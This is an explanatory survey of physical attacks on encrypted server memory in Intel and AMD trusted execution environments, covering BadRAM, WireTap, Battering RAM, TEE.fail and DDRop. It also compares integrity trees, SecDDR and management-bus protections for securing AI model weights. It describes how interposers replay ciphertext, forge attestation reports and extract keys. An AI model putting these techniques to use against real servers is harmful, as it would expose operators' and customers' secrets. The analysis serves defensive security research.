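An interposer under a DIMM sits beyond the memory controller. It sends the processor no requests, and it acts on the virtual machine's requests after the processor has checked them. When the virtual machine reads its permission setting, the processor translates the address, finds the correct owner in the table, and allows the read. The request then goes out over the bus, and the interposer returns Monday's ciphertext. The memory controller decrypts it with the right key and tweak, and the virtual machine gets `allow=1`. The table is correct throughout,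 but it records only who owns each page, not what the page should contain.

Ciphertext hiding stops the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, but the memory controller still has to send that ciphertext to the DIMM, where an interposer can record it. AMD's 2022 guidance lists both a malicious hypervisor and an attacker who monitors the memory bus, so its advice on padding and masking remains relevant on processors with ciphertext hiding.

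Because SEV-SNP has no MAC, an interposer can also alter data without causing an error. Asad and colleagues count corrupted memory as detectable because it decrypts to garbage, which an application's own integrity checks would reject. But many programs don't check the integrity of data in their own memory. If an interposer changed one 16-byte block of a model with a trillion one-byte weights, 16 weights would turn into random numbers, and the model would probably keep running.

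The ownership table is in ordinary memory outside the package, so it needs protection too. *RMPocalypse*, a study of how AMD's processors set up the table, found that an attacker could overwrite part of it during a brief period at startup. Changing 8 bytes compromised the whole table and therefore all of SEV-SNP's integrity guarantees, including those against software attacks.

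## What have experiments with memory interposers shown?

Between December 2024 and September 2026, academic researchers published five attacks on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD servers. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered secret keys by looking for repeated ciphertext. BadRAM, Battering RAM and DDRop interfered with the memory so that the processor accepted the wrong data. Several target Software Guard Extensions (SGX), an older Intel TEE that protects part of a program, called an enclave, instead of a whole virtual machine.

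| Attack | Year | Memory | TEEs attacked | Main property that failed | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | 2024 | Modules that report a false size | SEV-SNP | Integrity | Under $10 |
| WireTap | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX | Confidentiality | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | 2025 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Integrity and freshness | About $50 |
| TEE.fail | 2025 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Confidentiality | Under $1,000 |
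| DDRop | 2026 | DDR5 | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Freshness | $159 in parts |

### Reading keys from ciphertext that repeats

Memory interposers used to be expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) cites a cost of about $170,000 from the 2019 study *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. The attack in that study used only the addresses on the bus, but recovered most of the sensitive data from a spell checker and from Memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory. At the time, companies that rely on TEEs could argue that few attackers would have the equipment.

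The WireTap attack weakened that argument. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University built a passive interposer for DDR4 memory from second-hand electronics for less than $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. They used it on a server with SGX, which encrypts memory deterministically, and extracted the key the server uses to sign its attestation reports. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, says this takes under 45 minutes. With the key, the researchers could sign false reports that Intel's own verification software accepted.

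WireTap worked only on DDR4, which Intel's third-generation Xeons use. TDX runs on later Xeons with DDR5, a faster memory that is harder to monitor. Four weeks after the WireTap disclosure, researchers at the same two universities published TEE.fail, which works on DDR5. Chuang and colleagues tested it on a fifth-generation Xeon and an AMD Zen 5 EPYC processor.

The researchers' interposer could observe only one memory channel, while DDR5 servers running SGX or TDX have 16 because Intel requires at least eight DIMMs. So the researchers also needed control of the operating system's kernel to steer the data they wanted onto the observed channel and out of the processor's caches. The server's operator would have this control, but an outsider who gets into a data center for an hour wouldn't. The attack takes three minutes, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure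 Enclaves* (2025).

On the Intel server, the researchers targeted a signing key in an enclave on which both SGX and TDX attestation depend. When this enclave signs something, its software fills a table with calculated values, then looks up one entry for each piece of a secret number. Because the encryption is deterministic, an entry has the same ciphertext when the software writes it and when it reads it back. The researchers matched these ciphertexts during a single signature to learn which entries the software had used. This gave them the secret number, from which they could calculate the signing key.

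The server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, meaning it had all the current security updates, so a customer who rejected every out-of-date server would still have accepted it.

Better protection for Intel's signing enclave would not prevent every attack, because Chuang and colleagues also took a private key directly from an application's enclave, without using the attestation key. The application belonged to Secret Network, a blockchain whose servers all share one master key, and the private key gave the researchers access to that master key. An AI company's virtual machine also holds keys, including the one that decrypts the model's weights. Whether an interposer could recover that key depends on how the software uses it. The TEE.fail experiments extracted keys for signatures and key exchange, which leave recognizable patterns in memory, but did not extract weights.

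On the AMD server, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine. Neither OpenSSL's protection against timing leaks nor AMD's ciphertext hiding prevented this. The keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, so extracting them did not break AMD's attestation.

Intel accepts that the results apply to more processors than the one tested. Its notice on TEE.fail lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons as well as Xeon 6. This is reasonable, since the weakness is in the type of encryption and not in one model's design.

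### What TEE.fail showed about GPUs

TEE.fail also affected NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, though the interposer was not connected to a GPU. A customer of a confidential GPU usually relies on two attestations, one for the virtual machine and one for the GPU. The customer also depends on software in the virtual machine to confirm that the attested GPU is the one attached to the attested virtual machine.

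Chuang and colleagues had an Intel key, so they could forge the first report. They then presented a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. They tested this on two applications built with dstack, a software kit for running programs under TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, in which people write and run code, and the other is a front end for a language model. Both applications passed NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection.

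A customer who trusted the two reports would send prompts, or the key to a model's weights, to an ordinary computer that the attacker could read at will, which could be as harmful as a break of the GPU's own security. But the researchers did not extract an NVIDIA signing key, decrypt traffic to a GPU or read the memory of a GPU in confidential mode. SecurityWeek writes that stolen keys can be used to compromise NVIDIA's GPU Confidential Computing, which is true of the attestation but not of the encryption.

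The experiments covered two applications, so extending their results to all confidential GPUs is an inference. The inference is strong for any service where the customer's only evidence about the GPU comes through an Intel attestation, because a forged report undermines every later check by the virtual machine. It is weaker where the customer can identify the server another way. The experiments also used Intel's TDX, and the AMD results did not include a stolen attestation key.

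### Two addresses for one memory cell

BadRAM led AMD to add a defense against memory aliasing, although it doesn't use an interposer. When a server starts, it reads each memory module's size and other data from a small chip on the module. The researchers changed this data. According to AMD's description, which the server maker MiTAC Computing reproduces, the change makes the module appear larger than it is.

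Suppose a 32 GB module reports 64 GB. The processor assigns 64 GB of addresses, but the module has memory cells for only half of them, so each cell has two addresses.

This defeats AMD's page-ownership table, which has an entry for each page of addresses and can't show that two pages are in the same place in memory. A confidential virtual machine can own the page at one address while the hypervisor owns the page at the other. When the hypervisor writes to its own page, the processor checks the table and allows the write, and the data lands in the virtual machine's memory.

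The hypervisor can now restore Monday's ciphertext for `allow=1`. The virtual machine reads it at the original address, so the tweak matches and the setting decrypts correctly. The BadRAM researchers summarize the problem in the talk abstract *When Memory Lies*. Newer TEEs use weaker encryption so that they can protect more memory, and they rely on access control to compensate, but aliasing bypasses that control.

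The BadRAM researchers used less than $10 worth of equipment to fake attestation reports and insert backdoors into virtual machines protected by SEV-SNP, according to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*. AMD rated the flaw medium severity. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, Intel's processors are also affected in principle, but attackers have more options on AMD's.

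Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX already had two defenses, according to *Rogue Memory*, a summary of the BadRAM findings. Trusted firmware looks for aliases at startup, and the memory itself holds a record of which data is protected. The second defense works because TDX can keep its ownership bit next to the data on the DIMM, so a hypervisor that writes through an alias also clears the bit for the cell it writes to. AMD keeps its record in a table elsewhere in memory, which such a write doesn't change.

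### AMD's check at startup, and how Battering RAM gets past it

AMD responded to BadRAM by adding its own check for aliases at startup. Asad and colleagues explain that the attestation report includes the result in a field for platform features, so a customer can refuse to use a server whose firmware hasn't done the check.

The check works against BadRAM because the processor must read the false size at startup to use the extra addresses, so the aliases already exist when the firmware looks for them.

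The researchers at KU Leuven and their colleagues then built the Battering RAM interposer, which creates aliases only after startup. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), the abstract of a talk on the two attacks, calls this runtime memory aliasing. The attestation report is still accurate, because the firmware completed the check and no aliases existed then. Repeating the check while the server runs might not help much, because an attacker could turn off the redirection during each check.

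Redirection lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents, and The Hacker News reports that it works against both SGX and SEV-SNP. The damage is greater on SGX servers that use one key for all protected memory. There, an attacker can start their own enclave and have the processor decrypt another enclave's data for it, provided the data appears at the same address. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine a separate key, so one machine's ciphertext would decrypt to noise in another. An attacker would have to restore a virtual machine's own old data instead.

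WireTap and Battering RAM exploit the same kind of encryption. The WireTap researchers say their attack mainly breaches confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly breaches integrity (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Either kind of breach can lead to the other. An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge reports, and one who can change protected memory can often make a program reveal its secrets.

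Battering RAM's experiments covered only DDR4, and the published results are for Intel and AMD. The researchers also warned Arm that the method might apply to its Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), a TEE for Arm processors. According to Red Hot Cyber, Arm replied that its guarantees don't cover physical access.

### Lost writes on DDR5

For about a year after Battering RAM, servers with DDR5 seemed safe from active interposers because DDR5 sends commands and addresses in a different format from DDR4, which makes redirection impractical. TEE.fail worked on DDR5 but could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down, which an attentive customer might have noticed.

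*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that makes the memory module discard a write without the processor detecting it. The old data stays in place, and the processor later reads it as if it were new. The attacker doesn't need to record or decrypt data or change an address. The interposer runs at the memory's full speed, and the researchers say someone could install it in minutes. After that, the attacker controls it through the server's software. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports the researchers' claim that this is the first active interposer attack on DDR5.

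In the permission setting example, the attacker would let Monday's `allow=1` through and discard Tuesday's `allow=0`. The researchers chose a more powerful target, the page tables that TDX uses to translate a virtual machine's addresses. The TDX module fills each new table with empty entries before use. If the attacker discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory. The attacker prepares these old contents so that they decrypt to valid entries, which give the attacker's own virtual machine access to any physical address in the server.

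The attacker's next step depends on the integrity mode. In logical integrity, the default, the attacker's virtual machine can overwrite other virtual machines' data. The ownership bit doesn't prevent this, presumably because it records only that some confidential virtual machine wrote the line, not which one. Because the two virtual machines have different keys, the victim's data turns into random noise, which is enough to change a single-bit setting.

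De Meulemeester and colleagues used the noise to turn on a victim virtual machine's debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read the machine's memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of setting the right bit to 1. Once an attempt succeeded, the hypervisor copied the victim's memory in plaintext. They then restored the original ciphertext, and the victim kept running with its attestation unchanged. If the virtual machine had been loading a model, the copy would have included the model's weights.

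Cryptographic integrity stops this attack on other virtual machines, because each machine's memory lines need MACs that depend on its own key. It doesn't stop attackers from changing the data of their own virtual machine, because they can use that machine's key. That data includes the launch measurement, a digest of the software that the virtual machine started with. The researchers replaced it with the digest of a trusted program and asked the TDX module for an attestation report. The resulting report was properly signed but described software that wasn't running.

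For the forgery in TEE.fail, the researchers stole a key. If Intel learns of such a theft, it can in principle revoke the key and have customers reject its signatures. In DDRop, the server itself produces the false report, so there is no stolen key to revoke.

The results for AMD are less complete. The researchers state that DDRop can interfere with virtual machines under SEV-SNP, but the debug-mode attack and the forged measurement were both demonstrated on TDX.

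### Which defenses would have stopped which attack

The table compares three defenses against the five attacks. Experiments support the entries on AMD's startup check, on ciphertext hiding in TEE.fail and on the two parts of DDRop. The other entries follow from how the defenses work.

| Attack | A MAC for every line | Alias check at startup | Ciphertext hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Stops it | Stops it | Doubtful |
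| Battering RAM | Stops altered data and data from another address, but not old data | No effect | No effect |
| WireTap and TEE.fail | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| DDRop | Protects other virtual machines, but not attestation | No effect | No effect |

A MAC can stop BadRAM because the attacker can write to memory only through software. The hypervisor can write old ciphertext through an alias, but the memory controller generates a MAC for that write, and that MAC won't match the one required when the virtual machine reads the data. An interposer can avoid this mismatch by leaving the old data and its MAC in place together. A MAC can't detect WireTap or TEE.fail, because neither attack changed the data.

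A passive interposer creates no aliases for the startup check to find, and neither does DDRop.

Ciphertext hiding is of doubtful value against BadRAM because the alias appears to be the hypervisor's own memory, so the memory controller may not withhold its contents.

A server could have all three defenses turned on and still be vulnerable to TEE.fail and to part of DDRop. Stopping TEE.fail would require encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same value, and stopping DDRop would require the processor to check that the data it reads is the latest version.

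### How the manufacturers responded

AMD fixed BadRAM with firmware but planned no fixes for the interposer attacks. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, which responds to a report from the Battering RAM researchers, places the attack outside SEV-SNP's published threat model. AMD gave the same reason for TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (October 2025). Intel also treats WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail as out of scope.

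AMD doesn't apply this rule to every physical attack. In December 2025 it released firmware updates against an attack that could let someone run their own code on its security processor. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* says the attack needs physical access and is outside the threat model, but that AMD decided to fix it anyway. AMD may have made this exception partly because it can update firmware on servers that customers already have.

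Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't alter the memory encryption engine through a microcode update, the usual way to correct a processor after its sale. A fix would require new processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from these attacks, calls waiting for them unrealistic. Intel once sold processors that resisted this kind of attack. Their version of SGX, made for personal computers, changed the tweak on every write, so the same data produced a new ciphertext each time. Intel discontinued it, partly because it reduced performance.

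## How can a processor detect stale memory, and why do large servers rarely do it?

A processor can detect a replayed line if each line's MAC includes a version number, but it needs a safe place to keep the latest numbers. One tebibyte (TiB) of memory, or 2<sup>40</sup> bytes, has 2<sup>34</sup> lines of 64 bytes. At 56 bits each, the size Intel once used, the version numbers would fill 112 GiB, far more than fits on a processor. They have to go into ordinary memory, where an interposer can put back an old line with its old MAC and version number, which would all match.

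### How an integrity tree works

An integrity tree protects a large amount of memory with a small value on the processor. In the classic form, the Merkle tree, the processor computes a MAC for each line, then one for each group of eight MACs, and so on until a single value, the root, is left. Since the root depends on every line below it, an attacker who restores an old line would also have to restore the old root, which never leaves the chip.

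Rogers, Chhabra and colleagues, in *Using Address Independent Seed Encryption and Bonsai Merkle Trees*, showed that the tree doesn't have to cover the data at all. They start from a MAC that includes a counter, which serves as the version number:

M = H<sub>K</sub>(C, address, counter)

An old ciphertext and its old MAC match only the old counter. If the processor can be sure the counter is current, replaying the old ciphertext and MAC fails, so the tree needs to protect only the counters. An 8-bit counter is 1/64 the size of its memory line, which makes the tree much smaller. In simulations of a machine with 1 GB of memory, protecting only the counters cut the extra storage from 33.5% to 21.5% and the average slowdown from 12.1% to 1.8%.

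Intel used the same idea in the first version of SGX, which Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes in detail. Each node of Intel's tree is a 64-byte line with eight 56-bit counters and a 56-bit MAC. The MAC covers the eight counters and one more counter from the node above, called the parent:

M<sub>node</sub> = H<sub>K</sub>(c<sub>0</sub>, …, c<sub>7</sub>, parent counter)

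The counters at the bottom are the version numbers of the data lines, and the counters at the top are on the chip. When the processor writes a line, it raises one counter at every level. *Phoenix* (Alwadi, Mohaisen and Awad, 2019) points out that the hardware can compute the MACs for all levels at once, because each node's MAC depends on counters and not on the MACs below it. In a Merkle tree, the hardware has to finish one level before it starts the next.

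### One read and one failed replay

Suppose the tree has only one level of nodes in memory, with the parent counters on the chip. The permission setting's version number is in node N, next to those of seven neighboring lines. The virtual machine writes `allow=1` on Monday and `allow=0` on Tuesday, with no other writes under N in between:

| Item | Where it is | After Monday's write | After Tuesday's write |
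|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext of the line | Memory | C<sub>Mon</sub> | C<sub>Tue</sub> |
| MAC of the line | Memory | Computed with version 7 | Computed with version 8 |
| Version number in node N | Memory | 7 | 8 |
| MAC of node N | Memory | Computed with parent counter 20 | Computed with parent counter 21 |
| Parent counter | On the chip | 20 | 21 |

When the program next reads the setting, the processor takes these steps:

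1. It fetches the line, the line's MAC and node N from memory.
2. It computes N's MAC from the eight counters in N and the 21 on the chip. The result matches, so the processor can trust version number 8.
3. It computes the line's MAC with version 8. This matches too, so it decrypts the line and passes `allow=0` to the program.

If an interposer supplies Monday's line and MAC, step 3 fails because that MAC was made with version 7. If the interposer also supplies Monday's node N, the version number is 7 and the line would pass step 3, but step 2 fails because the old node's MAC was made with parent counter 20 and the counter on the chip is now 21. In a taller tree, the attacker could also replay the parent node and the nodes above it, but the checks would always end at a counter on the chip.

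Dropping writes, as DDRop does, fails for the same reason. If the interposer drops every write on Tuesday, memory still holds Monday's values, but the on-chip counter has gone up to 21.

On a write, the processor also has to verify node N's old contents before updating the node. Otherwise an attacker could put an old version number for a neighboring line into N just before the update, and the processor would compute a new, valid MAC that covers the old number.

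The original SGX resisted attacks like TEE.fail because it derived its keystream from the address and the version number. This encryption needed the tree to be safe, because an attacker who could reset a version number could make the processor reuse a keystream. Addresses on the bus stayed readable, and Gueron states that hiding them was not a goal.

After a failed check, the processor discarded the data, stopped all memory traffic and had to restart with new keys. An attacker therefore got one guess per restart, with one chance in 2<sup>56</sup> of success. Gueron estimates that even at one restart per millisecond, a successful forgery would take about two million years on a single machine.

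Gueron included replay protection to keep attestation trustworthy. Without replay protection, an attacker could load a forged program, record its memory, load the genuine program in the same place and then put the forged code back. The processor would run the forged program while reporting the genuine program's identity. Ten years later, DDRop achieved a similar result on TDX, which has no integrity tree.

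### The 96 megabytes that SGX protected

By default, the original SGX reserved 128 MB of memory, of which programs could use 96 MB. The version numbers took up 12 MB, the MACs another 12 MB and the upper levels of the tree about 1.7 MB. The remainder was mostly gaps that made addresses easier to calculate. The top of the tree needed only 4 KB of storage on the chip.

Reading one line could take six memory accesses: the line, its MAC, its version number and three higher nodes of the tree. To reduce the number of accesses, Intel added a small cache for tree nodes. A node in the cache has already passed its check and an attacker can't reach it, so the processor can treat it like the root and stop there. If the version number is in the cache, the processor fetches only the line and its MAC from memory.

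Gueron measured the slowdown in a program that plays Go, using ten different inputs. It ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%, but the whole program fitted into the protected region. Programs that need more space have to keep moving pages in and out of it, and Dong and colleagues cite studies in which some ran five times slower.

A 96 MB region can hold passwords and signing keys, but only about one ten-thousandth of a model with a trillion one-byte weights.

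### What a tree for a whole server would cost

Each extra level in an 8-branch tree multiplies the memory it can cover by eight. Eleven levels cover 8<sup>11</sup> = 2<sup>33</sup> lines, half of what 1 TiB needs, so the tree needs 12. With 64 branches per node, five levels cover 2<sup>30</sup> lines and six cover 2<sup>36</sup>, so six are enough. The storage for 1 TiB of data follows from the size of the nodes, at 64 bytes each, and of the MACs, at 8 bytes per line:

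| | 8 branches per node | 64 branches per node |
|---|---|---|
| Levels, including the root | 12 | 6 |
| Version numbers | 128 GiB | 16 GiB |
| Upper levels of the tree | 18 GiB | 0.25 GiB |
| MACs for the data | 128 GiB | 128 GiB |
| Total | 274 GiB | 144 GiB |

Designers can reduce these figures by storing the MACs in the memory's ECC bits, as TDX does. The MACs then need no extra space, and the 64-branch tree adds less than 2% to the memory.

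Fitting 64 counters into one 64-byte node is hard because each gets less than a byte. A common solution is the split counter, in which the 64 lines of a 4-kilobyte page share one 64-bit counter and each line also has its own 7-bit counter. The two together form the line's version number. *Streamlining Integrity Tree Updates for Secure Persistent Non-Volatile Memory* (Freij, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports that this cuts counter storage from 12.5% of memory to 1.56%. But a 7-bit counter has only 128 values, and when it runs out, the processor has to raise the shared counter and re-encrypt the whole page.

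Storage is therefore manageable, but memory traffic is harder to reduce. If none of the nodes is cached, one read in a 12-level tree requires fetching 11 nodes from memory as well as the line itself. Dong and colleagues give a figure of up to 13 additional accesses for a rack with 28 TB of memory.

Caching works well when a program uses neighboring data, because one node covers many lines. It should therefore suit model weights, which software tends to read in long, continuous runs. Programs that access scattered addresses gain much less. Dong and colleagues cite a hit rate of only 60–70% for a version-number cache of 32 KB per core. Cached nodes also leave less room for the program's data. In simulations by Rogers and colleagues, the nodes of a conventional Merkle tree took up as much as half of a 1 MB cache.

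The same problem affects specialized AI chips that keep data in external memory. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) notes that MACs alone don't prevent replay on these chips, and that checking a tree adds memory accesses and computation.

Some CXL devices use memory that keeps its contents without power, which adds another difficulty. After a crash, the tree has to match the data again, so the processor can't leave recent updates in a cache that loses power. Freij and colleagues calculate that each write would need 960 clock cycles to update a 12-level tree one level at a time, at 80 cycles per level. The alternative is to rebuild the tree after a crash, and Alwadi and colleagues cite an estimate that this would take 7.8 hours for 8 TB of memory.

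### What Intel gave up to cover more memory

When Intel brought SGX to large servers, it removed the tree. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains why. Customers had begun to run whole applications inside enclaves and needed far more protected memory. Intel could have stored more counters on the chip, but doubling that storage only doubles the protected memory. It could have added levels to the tree, but the traffic from the tree already slowed programs that used a lot of SGX memory. Without the tree, the only overhead left was a short delay for encryption.

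According to their comparison, both versions protect against software that reads, alters or replays memory. Against hardware attacks, the server version loses the other version's integrity and replay protection and provides only partial confidentiality.

Removing the tree also made memory aliasing a problem for software security. In the original SGX, if someone changed protected memory through a second address, the processor detected the change when it next read the line. For the server version, Intel instead put an ownership bit in the ECC memory to detect writes from outside the protected region. Two addresses inside the region can also reach the same cell. Johnson and colleagues write that no hardware they could add would detect this at runtime, so firmware looks for such aliases at startup. Battering RAM later got around that kind of check by creating its aliases after startup.

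In one attack, software changes a memory module's settings so that writes don't take effect. The original SGX protected against this. DDRop produces the same effect with an interposer, and the server version of SGX has no defense against it.

The decision was easier to defend in 2021, when memory interposers were still expensive, than it is now. But the performance problem that led to it remains.

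The same Intel engineers did keep replay protection on one link, the one between the processors in a two-processor server. SGX data crosses it whenever a program on one processor uses memory attached to the other. Intel encrypts this traffic with a counter and also protects it against tampering. No tree is necessary because the processors at both ends can count messages. An ordinary DIMM can't count messages, so several researchers have proposed adding that ability.

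### Memory that counts messages

If the processor and the memory module share a key and a message counter, they can set up an authenticated channel, which protects the memory bus much as a PCIe link is protected. Every read and write carries a MAC that depends on the current count, so an attacker can't reuse a recorded message later. The module holds the latest data, and neither side needs a tree.

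An earlier research design, InvisiMem, did this with memory chips stacked on a logic chip in a single package. The logic chip checked every message, and no wires between it and the memory chips were exposed. That type of memory failed commercially, and the method doesn't carry over easily to DIMMs. A DIMM splits each 64-byte line across many chips, so no chip has the whole line it would need to compute the line's MAC. A central buffer chip could collect the pieces, but Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues explain that it would force the memory to run at a lower speed. An attacker could also place an interposer on the wires between the buffer and the memory chips.

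Their own design, SecDDR, avoids both problems by leaving all MAC checks to the processor. The module only has to encrypt and decrypt MACs, which takes very little logic. A write and a later read work like this:

1. The processor computes the line's MAC from the data and the address. It combines the MAC with a one-time pad, a string of bits derived from the shared key and the current message count, and sends the result with the data.
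2. The module's ECC chip, which stores the MACs, removes the pad and stores the plain MAC. Both sides raise their count.
3. When the processor reads the line, the ECC chip encrypts the stored MAC with a new pad for the current count and sends it back with the data.
4. The processor removes the pad and checks the MAC.

Suppose an interposer records `allow=1` and its encrypted MAC on Monday, when the count is 500, and replays them on Tuesday, when the count is 900. The processor then removes the pad for 900 from a MAC encrypted with the pad for 500, which gives a wrong MAC, and the check fails. The attacker can't prepare a recording that would pass because the plain MAC never crosses the bus.

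Removing a DIMM and later plugging it back in with its old contents doesn't work for an attacker either, because the module's count has only a one in 2<sup>64</sup> chance of matching the processor's.

### Writes that go to the wrong place

Encrypted MACs alone would not stop an interposer from redirecting Tuesday's write to another address. Monday's line and its stored MAC would stay where they were, and the ECC chip would send that MAC encrypted with a fresh pad on the next read, so the processor would accept the stale line.

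SecDDR therefore has the memory check the address before it stores anything. DDR4 and DDR5 chips can already verify a short checksum (CRC) on incoming data. SecDDR includes the address in this checksum and encrypts the checksum with a second pad that also depends on the address. If the interposer changes the address, the ECC chip derives the wrong pad, so the checksum doesn't match and the chip detects the redirection.

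The checksum has 16 bits, so a random change has one chance in 65,536 of passing. Memory buses have occasional natural errors, and an attacker could try to hide failed attempts among them. Even at the highest error rate the memory standard allows, the attacker could hide only about one attempt every 11 days per channel, and Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues estimate that it would take 1,385 years to reach an even chance of success. This estimate holds only if the server treats an unusual number of errors as an attack. If the server retried after every error, an attacker could make 65,536 attempts very quickly.

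Dropping a write, as DDRop does, makes the two counts differ, so every later read fails. An attacker could try to keep the counts equal by turning the write into a read and intercepting the reply. SecDDR prevents this by using even counts for reads and odd counts for writes.

### What SecDDR would gain and what it would require

Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues tested SecDDR only in simulation, on a four-core processor with 16 GB of DDR4 memory. With AES-XTS encryption, it ran within 1% of the speed of memory that was encrypted but had no replay protection. On average, it was 18.8% faster than a 64-branch tree.

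Part of that lead comes from the encryption. The tree used counters for both encryption and freshness, while this version of SecDDR used AES-XTS, which needs no counters. When both designs used counters, SecDDR's lead fell to 9.6%. Encryption in the faster AES-XTS version is still deterministic, so it would stop DDRop but not TEE.fail. A server that had to resist both attacks would need the version with counters, which performed within 3% of counter-based encryption alone.

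The results also varied widely between programs. Several graph-search programs, which jump around in memory, ran about 50% to 65% faster with SecDDR than with the tree, even when both used counters. A tree for 1 TiB would have more levels than the simulated one, so SecDDR's advantage would probably be greater on a real server with that much memory.

The design would require small changes to the ECC chips. Each would need a key, a counter, encryption circuits and a private key from the manufacturer to identify itself. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues expect these additions to take up less than 1.5 square millimeters per chip and to raise a DDR5 module's power use by less than 5%. The other memory chips could stay as they are. If one of them returned old data, the ECC chip would still supply the new MAC, and the check would fail.

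A customer would then have to trust the memory manufacturer as well as the processor manufacturer. Both manufacturers would also have to introduce the feature together, because neither half works alone. Intel and Arm helped fund the research, but that doesn't mean either company plans to build the feature.

### Other proposals, and what manufacturers have done

Toleo, the system by Dong and colleagues, keeps version numbers in a trusted CXL device. It needs no tree because the processor can trust the numbers it gets. The device combines memory and logic in one package, so the wires between them aren't exposed. The data and its MACs stay in ordinary memory.

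The device has to be small because this kind of memory is expensive. Dong and colleagues rely on the fact that programs often write neighboring lines a similar number of times, so the lines' version numbers are equal or close. In the most common case, 12 bytes are enough to store the version numbers for a 4-kilobyte page. The device also stores only the lower 27 bits of each 64-bit number. Because such short numbers eventually repeat, they start from random values and are kept secret, so an attacker can't tell when an old line would match. With these savings, one 168 GB device could serve 28 TB of memory at an estimated 2% loss of speed.

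*YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending the trusted boundary into the memory chips. The processor and the memory agree on a key, and all data crosses the bus under encryption that includes a MAC. The main purpose is to let the memory do calculations on confidential data. Running small language models this way reduced speed by 34% with 8-bit numbers and 9.3% with 32-bit numbers. The design is for small devices outside data centers and isn't a replacement for the DIMMs in an AI server.

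Commercial products have mostly limited freshness protection to small amounts of memory. Fakhrzadehgan and colleagues mention that Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, protects part of its memory against replay. Intel's engineers in 2021 and The Hacker News (2026) both say that servers leave this protection out because it would have to cover a large amount of memory. As of April 2026, Intel had not added freshness to either of TDX's integrity modes.

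## What can be read or changed on management buses?

A GPU server also has slow buses for starting, monitoring and repairing the machine. I2C connects many small chips over two shared wires, one for data and one for timing. SMBus is a variant of I2C with stricter rules for system management, and I3C is a faster successor. SPI usually connects a processor to the chip that stores its firmware, or to a separate security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

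Model weights are too large for an attacker to copy over a management bus. At one megabit per second, copying a terabyte would take about three months, while copying a 256-bit key would take about a quarter of a millisecond.

| Traffic | What an interposer could learn | What an interposer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and power readings | When the server is busy | False readings could make the server slow down or shut off |
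| Inventory | Which parts and versions the server has | A part could seem to be missing or newer than it is |
| Firmware updates | The firmware version, and the code if it isn't encrypted | An update could fail or arrive as an older version |
| Power and reset commands | When a chip restarts | A chip could restart or lose power |
| Memory-module data | The module's size and speed | The module could appear larger than it is |
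| Traffic to a TPM | Keys that the TPM releases | The record of which software the server started |

Encrypting PCIe, NVLink and memory doesn't protect traffic on management buses, because the encryption happens in the PCIe ports, NVLink ports and memory controllers, which that traffic doesn't pass through. A simple temperature sensor has no encryption hardware. An interposer in a PCIe slot could record ciphertext from the data lanes and plaintext from the SMBus contacts in the same connector.

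Apart from keys, most of what an attacker could read on management buses has little value, though a firmware version helps them choose a known bug to exploit.

Altered configuration data can do more harm because it can weaken a protection elsewhere. BadRAM defeated AMD's page-ownership table by changing the memory size stored in a chip on the memory module. An interposer on the wires to that chip could presumably supply the same false size without rewriting the chip.

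Denial of service is the easiest attack, since anyone who can reach a reset wire can restart the chip it connects to.

### What NVIDIA locks in confidential mode

The BMC normally gives a technician almost complete control of a server. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that a technician can use it to access a virtual desktop on the main processor, update the BIOS and GPU firmware, and read GPU performance counters, among other things. They call the possible effects of misuse catastrophic.

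In confidential mode, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs reportedly block every management path that could reach a customer's data. The remaining paths give only anonymous information about the card's health. The GPU also disables JTAG, a debugging interface that could otherwise provide a way into the chip.

A forged firmware update should fail too, since the GPU runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. Once the firmware loads, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset. An attacker might still try to install an old signed version with a known bug, so the customer needs to check the version in the attestation report. The operator can always disconnect the power, which NVIDIA leaves out of scope.

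These locks matter more to a customer than encrypting the bus would. The operator controls the BMC, so an encrypted connection between the BMC and the GPU would still end at a computer the operator can log in to. Encryption helps against someone who has access to the wires but not to the BMC, such as a visiting technician. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't list the commands that remain available, so customers have to trust NVIDIA that none is harmful.

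### An encrypted session on a slow bus

Many management devices exchange messages in a common format, the Management Component Transport Protocol (MCTP), which works over several kinds of bus. SPDM can run over MCTP, with the same certificates, signed challenge and key exchange that it uses for a GPU. The BMC usually starts by requesting the device's SPDM version and capabilities. Once the two sides have agreed on keys, they send further management messages inside encrypted ones.

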